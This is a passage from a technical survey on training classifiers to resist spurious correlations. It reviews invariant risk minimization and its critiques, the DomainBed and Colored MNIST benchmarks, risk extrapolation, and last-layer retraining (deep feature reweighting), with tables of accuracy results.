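For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-Y)^2$, with $f=\Phi(X)$, the gradient is $\mathbb E_e[f(f-Y)]$. In the example, the ERM solution has a gradient of $+0.29$ when $\sigma^2=10$ and $-0.29$ when $\sigma^2=20$, so smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment and larger predictions would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM stops there. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, so they can't cancel. Only two linear predictors, $\hat Y=X_1$ and $\hat Y=0$, have a gradient of zero in both environments, and the first has the lower loss.

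Arjovsky and colleagues proved a more general result for linear models, given enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. They could not extend it to nonlinear models, and they left open whether non-invariant predictors might avoid the penalty.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. The task is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right at most 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green according to its label, but swapped the color for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

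| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

In training, color matches the label 85% of the time on average, so it predicts the label better than shape does. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) proves that, in a simplified version with two binary features, regularized logistic regression follows the spurious feature once that feature's average correlation with the label exceeds the core feature's. Here the correlation is 0.7 for color and 0.5 for shape. A classifier that used only color would score 10% on the test environment, not far below ERM's 17.1%.

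IRM comes within about six points of the grayscale model, but the comparison with ERM was not quite fair. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's settings were chosen partly by test accuracy, while ERM's were arbitrary. They reran both methods with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 still generally had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the run that did best on the training objective had a higher test loss than a model that always predicts 0.

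### Predictors that escape the penalty

Kamath and colleagues also answered the question that Arjovsky and colleagues left open. They reduced Colored MNIST to a label $Y$ and two inputs, $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for color, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In environment $(\alpha,\beta)$, shape disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$, and color disagrees with it with probability $\beta$.

With the original training environments, $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, the method still finds the invariant predictor when $w$ is fixed as a single number. The result differs for training environments $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$ and test environment $(0.1, 0.9)$. "Scalar IRM" in the table is the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty goes to infinity.

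| Predictor | Prediction for $X_1=1,\,X_2=1$ | Prediction for $X_1=1,\,X_2=-1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| True IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM depends on color even more than ERM does. To see why, write $u$ and $v$ for the two predictions in the table. (Reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction.) For squared loss, the penalty requires only that $\mathbb E[f(f-Y)]=0$ in each environment. With $\alpha=0.1$, this becomes

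$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,u^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,v^2=(0.9-\beta)\,u+(\beta-0.1)\,v$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$. If they are equal for two values of $\beta$, the terms containing $\beta$ must match, so

$$0.8\,(v^2-u^2)=v-u\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad u=v\quad\text{or}\quad u+v=1.25$$

If $u=v$, the predictor ignores color, and the remaining terms give $u=0$ or $u=0.8$. If $u+v=1.25$, they give $u$ and $v$ the values 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. So two of the four solutions use color, and scalar IRM selects one of those two because it has the lowest training loss. Adding environments cannot rule these solutions out, because an equation linear in $\beta$ that holds at two values of $\beta$ holds at every value.

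True IRM does rule them out. Among examples with a prediction of 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so the best classifier on top of the prediction differs between environments. Checking only a single multiplier misses this because, in both environments, the prediction of 0.956 is slightly too high and the prediction of 0.294 is too low, and the two errors cancel in the gradient.

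The practical damage in this example is limited because all three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$. They therefore classify 90% of examples correctly in every environment and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with two kinds of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The environmental features have a mean of $y\mu_e$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and the vector $\mu_e$ differs between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, as long as the vectors $\mu_e$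 are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies IRM's constraints, uses environmental features and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

The problem can arise with just two environments and two environmental features. Suppose both features have variance 1 and $\mu_e$ is $(2,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. Each feature varies in strength, but their sum has a mean of $3y$ in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. IRM would treat the sum as invariant, even though it would usually predict the wrong label in an environment with $\mu_e=(-2,-1)$. Adding a third training environment would usually reveal that the sum is not invariant. But photographs may have thousands of environmental features, and datasets rarely have that many environments.

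For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data falls where the predictor uses only invariant features, so the penalty is exponentially small and the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. On a test environment far from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example, and it can get almost all of them wrong if the spurious correlation reverses there.

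The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. The proof also depends on test data that falls where there was almost no training data. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every environment contains red and green versions of all the digits. According to Kamath and colleagues, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Without overlap, a network can identify an example's environment from the input and fit each environment separately.

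### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, then ran the largest early test of it. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, which compares nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average test accuracy for three ways of choosing settings.

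| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength partly to a larger network and data augmentation, which earlier comparisons often lacked.

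On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when researchers used test data to choose its settings. This is a serious practical problem, because models that use the spurious correlation score better on validation data from the training environments. Even with test data, IRM had a higher average than ERM only because of Colored MNIST, and it trailed ERM by 1.8 points on the other six datasets.

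One reply is that DomainBed mostly tests the wrong kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Ahuja and colleagues show that ERM and IRM converge to the same solution when only the inputs change. When the spurious correlation comes from a hidden common cause or an effect of the label, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the desired solution in the class of models they study. If so, IRM had little to gain on those six datasets. It could still do worse than ERM, though. On DomainNet, with settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

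### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, kept the worst-case objective and changed the mixtures it allows. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives both forms of their method. The first allows negative weights, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$, and the second, which is easier to optimize, penalizes differences in loss between environments:

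$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR^e(\theta)\qquad\qquad \min_\theta\ \sum_eR^e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)\big)$$

Giving some training environments negative weights allows extrapolation beyond them. In Colored MNIST, color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. Weights of 8 and $-7$ give $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$, the disagreement rate in the test environment.

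The variance penalty suits Colored MNIST because a classifier based on shape has the same error rate in every environment. The penalty fails on the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where the noise in $Y$ differs between environments. The invariant rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while $\hat Y=X_2$ has an error of 1 in both, so a strong penalty would select the wrong variable. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to methods of this type.

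### Invariance training in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results for IRM come from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and movie plots. They created spurious features in three ways: as an effect of the label, through a hidden common cause, and through biased selection of examples. When the correlation reversed at test time, IRMv1 beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine combinations of text type and spurious feature. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points below ERM.

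These conditions favored IRM, since the researchers controlled how much the correlation varied between environments and then reversed it completely. Grunenwald and colleagues also describe an earlier study where IRM helped little when the environments were MultiNLI's existing genres, and more when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias. So IRM can work if the environments expose the spurious correlation, but the data's existing divisions may not expose it.

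The strength of the penalty also matters. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) shows in simple models that some invariance penalties remove a spurious feature completely at a finite strength, while others only shrink its influence.

Other researchers combine invariance with reweighting. A model can have a low average loss in an environment and still do badly on its rare, difficult examples. In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore give such examples more weight within each environment. Applying these weights to both the prediction loss and the invariance penalty, rather than to the prediction loss alone, raised worst-group accuracy by 3.2 to 7.9 points on synthetic data.

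Some newer methods need no environment labels. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses only the order in which the data arrived, and trains features in which a statistical detector should find no change over time. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) takes pairs of inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. It uses the differences within each pair to identify directions in a pretrained network's features that a classifier should ignore, and removes them before training the classifier. On variants of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, this raised average accuracy under shift for all eight training objectives tested, including ERM and group DRO. Like Grunenwald and colleagues, Bai and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a classifier on its features.

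## Retraining only the last layer

Training a new classifier on top of an unchanged network can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues claim that a network usually learns the core features well through ordinary training, even on data with a strong spurious correlation. In their view, the model fails on minority groups because its last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

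The earlier layers of a network turn an input $x$ into a list of features $z(x)$. With two classes, the last layer computes a weighted sum of these features and predicts a class from its sign:

$$s(x)=w^\top z(x)+b$$

If some features respond to the bird and others to the background, new weights $w$ could make the model rely on the bird without changing the earlier layers.

### Evidence that ordinary training learns core features

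Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on images whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain gray. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94% |
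| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained with no minority images reached 94% accuracy once the backgrounds were removed, almost matching a network trained only on birds against a gray background.

The reverse task gave similar results, so networks are not simply biased toward backgrounds. When the networks had to classify the background and the bird was a perfectly correlated spurious feature in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, and it rose to 92.7% without the birds.

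Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Reweighting should work well here, because the last layer can reduce the background term and keep the bird term.

All these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, so they may have had good bird features before they saw Waterbirds. A second set of experiments avoids this problem by starting from random weights. It uses Dominoes, a family of datasets in which the top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows one of two classes that are harder to tell apart. Depending on the dataset, these are the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks.

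When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied on the top half alone and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to decode the core feature by fitting a logistic regression to each network's features, using data with equal numbers from each group. The decoded worst-group accuracy was 99% for the digits 7 and 9 and also high for coats and dresses, but decoding worked poorly for cars and trucks.

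A control experiment makes the result for clothes less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top halves alone and decoded the bottom halves from its features. The decoding accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. When the correlation was perfect, the networks trained on whole images did about the same as this control on clothes and vehicles, so there is little sign that they had learned anything about clothes or vehicles.

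But when just 1% of the training images broke the correlation, decoding beat the control on all three datasets and nearly matched a network trained on the bottom halves alone. This is probably because a perfectly predictive spurious feature leaves almost no loss for the core feature to reduce, while a few exceptions leave some.

Colored digits show the same gradual decline. In a version with five classes and five colors, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when 95% of the digits had their class's usual color. When all of them did, retraining raised it from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%.

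### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned decoding into a training method, deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. Run held-out examples with group labels through the remaining layers, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
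4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced subset $\hat{\mathcal D}$ by logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

With labels $y=\pm1$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{\mathcal D}}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y\,(w^\top z(x)+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, pushes many weights to exactly zero. On Waterbirds, the classifier has 2,048 features but only about 500 images to fit, so without a penalty it can easily use irrelevant features. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, averaging over three subsets instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%.

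The only setting to tune is $\lambda$. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on half of the validation set, chose the $\lambda$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
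| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Without using group labels for the training set, DFR beat group DRO on two datasets and trailed it by at most three points on the others. Its accuracy also depends much less than ERM's on how the first network was trained. On Waterbirds, DFR's worst-group accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 93.1% across the same eight settings in which ERM's varied by 52 points.

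### How much comes from the held-out data

The comparison with group DRO is not quite even, because DFR fits its last layer to the validation set, while group DRO uses that set only for tuning. This matters a lot on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, more than twice as many of each as the training set.

Balanced data helps even without DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation data, without using the training set. The network reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, achieving most of DFR's gain over ERM.

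DFR was also tested in versions that use the same data as group DRO and fit the last layer to a balanced subset of the training set.

| Data for the network | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training set | Training set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training set without minority groups | Training set | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

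Leaving the minority groups out of the network's initial training improved the result on three of the four datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network's features for minority examples it has trained on differ from its features for new ones, so a last layer fitted to those examples works less well on new ones.

The bottom row is also some of the best evidence for the original claim. The CelebA network in that row was trained without any images of blond men, and its worst-group accuracy was 21.7% before its last layer was replaced. With a new last layer on the same features, it did as well as group DRO.

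### How much comes from pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of ImageNet pretraining from that of training on the dataset itself. In the table, DFR always fits the last layer to validation data.

| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the dataset | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
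| No | Yes | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Yes | No | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from ImageNet. A network that never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while one that trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%. The training set has fewer than 4,800 images, which is probably too few to learn good bird features from scratch. CelebA, with over 160,000 training images, supports the claim much better, since DFR reached 85.0% there without any pretraining.

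If ordinary training already learns good enough features, specialized training should not improve them much. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in 2022 by using DFR to compare features from different training methods. Kirichenko and colleagues report that, in this comparison, ERM's features were highly competitive with group DRO's on several problems. This suggests that much of group DRO's advantage over ERM comes from the last layer.

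In 2022, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who had criticized IRM in 2020, similarly found that ERM's features work well in a new environment if the last layer is trained on data from that environment. Retraining the last layer does not replace IRM, which is meant for cases where no such data exists.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet models

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to naturally occurring correlations. To reduce reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, and retrained the last layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. On test images of this kind, the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the object fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

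To test reliance on texture, they used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A model's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow the shape. They retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures.

| Model | Training data | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
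| Standard network | Ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New last layer | Stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network retrained | Stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| New last layer | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network retrained | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Training a new last layer on stylized images alone achieved only about a fifth of the increase in shape bias that full training did. The standard network's features contain some information about shape, but apparently not enough for a linear classifier to rely on it. When both kinds of image were used, the two approaches gave similar results. A new last layer takes minutes to train on a single graphics processor.

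### Features that mix the lesion and the patch

Reweighting works best if core and spurious information are in separate features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions appear next to a colored patch stuck to the skin, but no malignant ones do. Le and colleagues added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets so that these sets included all four combinations of lesion type and patch.

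| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that the worst group improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group on which ERM did worst. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on a different group, benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 13 points rather than 21.

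The patches also probably did not cause most of ERM's errors. A model that treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion should do much worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but ERM did equally badly on both. Class imbalance is a more likely cause, since only 12% of the training images show malignant lesions. Retraining on balanced classes makes a model classify more lesions as malignant, which would raise accuracy on both malignant groups and lower it on both benign ones, as happened here.

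The more direct objection is that some individual features respond to both relevant and irrelevant parts of an image. Le and colleagues mapped which parts of an image activated each feature, and found some that respond only to lesions, some that respond to patches or other irrelevant areas, and some that respond to both. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which removed many of the irrelevant features, but it kept some of the mixed ones. These responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but responded to the patch instead when there was one.

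Retraining the last layer cannot fix a mixed feature by changing that feature's weight. If a feature is the sum of a lesion signal and a patch signal, the layer can cancel the patch signal only by subtracting another feature that measures the patch. If the lesion signal disappears whenever a patch is present, subtraction cannot recover it. However, the evidence for mixed features consists of example images from one dataset, and Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate.

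### When minority examples are very scarce

In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested DFR and group DRO with far fewer minority examples than the usual benchmarks provide. They used five image datasets:

- Squares, where the task is to judge the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling, with a watermark whose opacity goes with the label.
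- CelebA Blond, with gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17, which shows tissue with or without breast cancer, with a color cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles, where the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles and the spurious feature is their size.

Each dataset except Follicles had two versions, one with two minority groups and one with a single minority group. Every version had 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. Follicles kept its natural proportions, and its smallest group had 93 training images. The networks were ResNet-18s without pretraining.

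The table gives worst-group test accuracy with true group labels, including results for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the method that did best overall. CFKD generates altered images that flip the model's prediction, gets their correct labels from a teacher, and adds the ones the model misclassified to the training data.

| Dataset | Minority groups | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
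|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Two | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares | One | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| CelebA Smiling | Two | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| CelebA Smiling | One | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| CelebA Blond | Two | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| CelebA Blond | One | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17 | Two | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17 | One | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
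| Follicles | Two | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

On average, worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points with DFR, 26 with group DRO and 41 with CFKD. However, CFKD had extra help from a teacher network, which was trained on balanced data and took the place of a human expert.

Delzer and Bender also tested a weakened form of DFR. They fitted the last layer to training images, because holding some back would have left even fewer for the network, and they continued training the old last layer, without a penalty, instead of fitting a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. The exception was Follicles, where the network classified 81.6% of the 372 retraining images correctly before retraining, and DFR achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

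The study therefore provides little evidence about how well DFR works with a good held-out set. It does show that DFR is hard to use when a group has only ten labeled examples, because examples held back for retraining the last layer can't be used to train the network.

Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests with group labels inferred using SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps showing which image regions influenced each prediction. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and those usually required sorting the clusters by hand. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with the inferred labels.

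| Dataset | Minority groups | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Two | 1.8% | 5.0% | 49.0% |
| Squares | One | 12.0% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| CelebA Smiling | Two | 7.3% | 18.8% | 40.8% |
| Camelyon17 | One | 42.1% | 57.5% | 38.6% |
| Follicles | Two | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

Most results with inferred group labels were worse than with true labels, but group DRO's result on CelebA Smiling rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Better labels cannot explain this, because only 20% of the examples in one of the inferred minority groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the validation set, which has only two images per minority group, so choosing the best model is partly luck.

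### Retraining with fewer group labels

Several methods retrain the last layer but try to avoid labeling groups. Qiu and colleagues (2023) fit the last layer to held-out examples, giving more weight to those on which the original model has a high loss. Their method does not need a group-balanced set, but it still uses group labels for tuning.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, also tune without group labels. They split the held-out data in two, take the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class from one part, and fit the last layer to these. High-loss examples come disproportionately from minority groups, so the selection is more balanced than the original data.

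Ghaznavi and colleagues use the other part to choose $k$. They divide it into environments with an existing algorithm, which looks for the division that violates IRM's condition as strongly as possible, and keep the model with the best accuracy in its worst environment. They report near-optimal worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a third image dataset. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, they use a version that still needs group labels to choose $k$.

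Working without group labels can be an advantage when there are several spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two and provided group labels for only one. Methods that relied less on those labels better reduced dependence on both features, because balancing the labeled groups does not address the correlation with the unlabeled feature.

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) changes the features of the training examples instead of selecting examples. It starts with the features of a small class-balanced set. In each round, it trains the last layer on these features for a few steps, measures the layer's loss on the hardest validation examples in each class, and adjusts the features to reduce that loss. The rest of the network stays fixed, and the method uses group labels only to choose the final model.

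HSFM's worst-group accuracy was within one percentage point of DFR's on Waterbirds (93.1% against 92.3%), CelebA and Dominoes. It had a clearer lead on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with only 81 validation images, where it scored 77.2% against DFR's 72.8%. DFR has to fit its last layer to those 81 images, while HSFM uses them only to guide changes to features from the training set.

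Yazdan Parast and colleagues also trained only a last layer on features from a much larger pretrained model, a version of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.4% with ordinary training and 80.5% with HSFM. HSFM reached 93.1% with a smaller ResNet-50 whose earlier layers had been trained on Waterbirds, so a larger pretrained model does not guarantee better features for the task. Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge that their method may require fine-tuning the whole network when the features are not informative enough.
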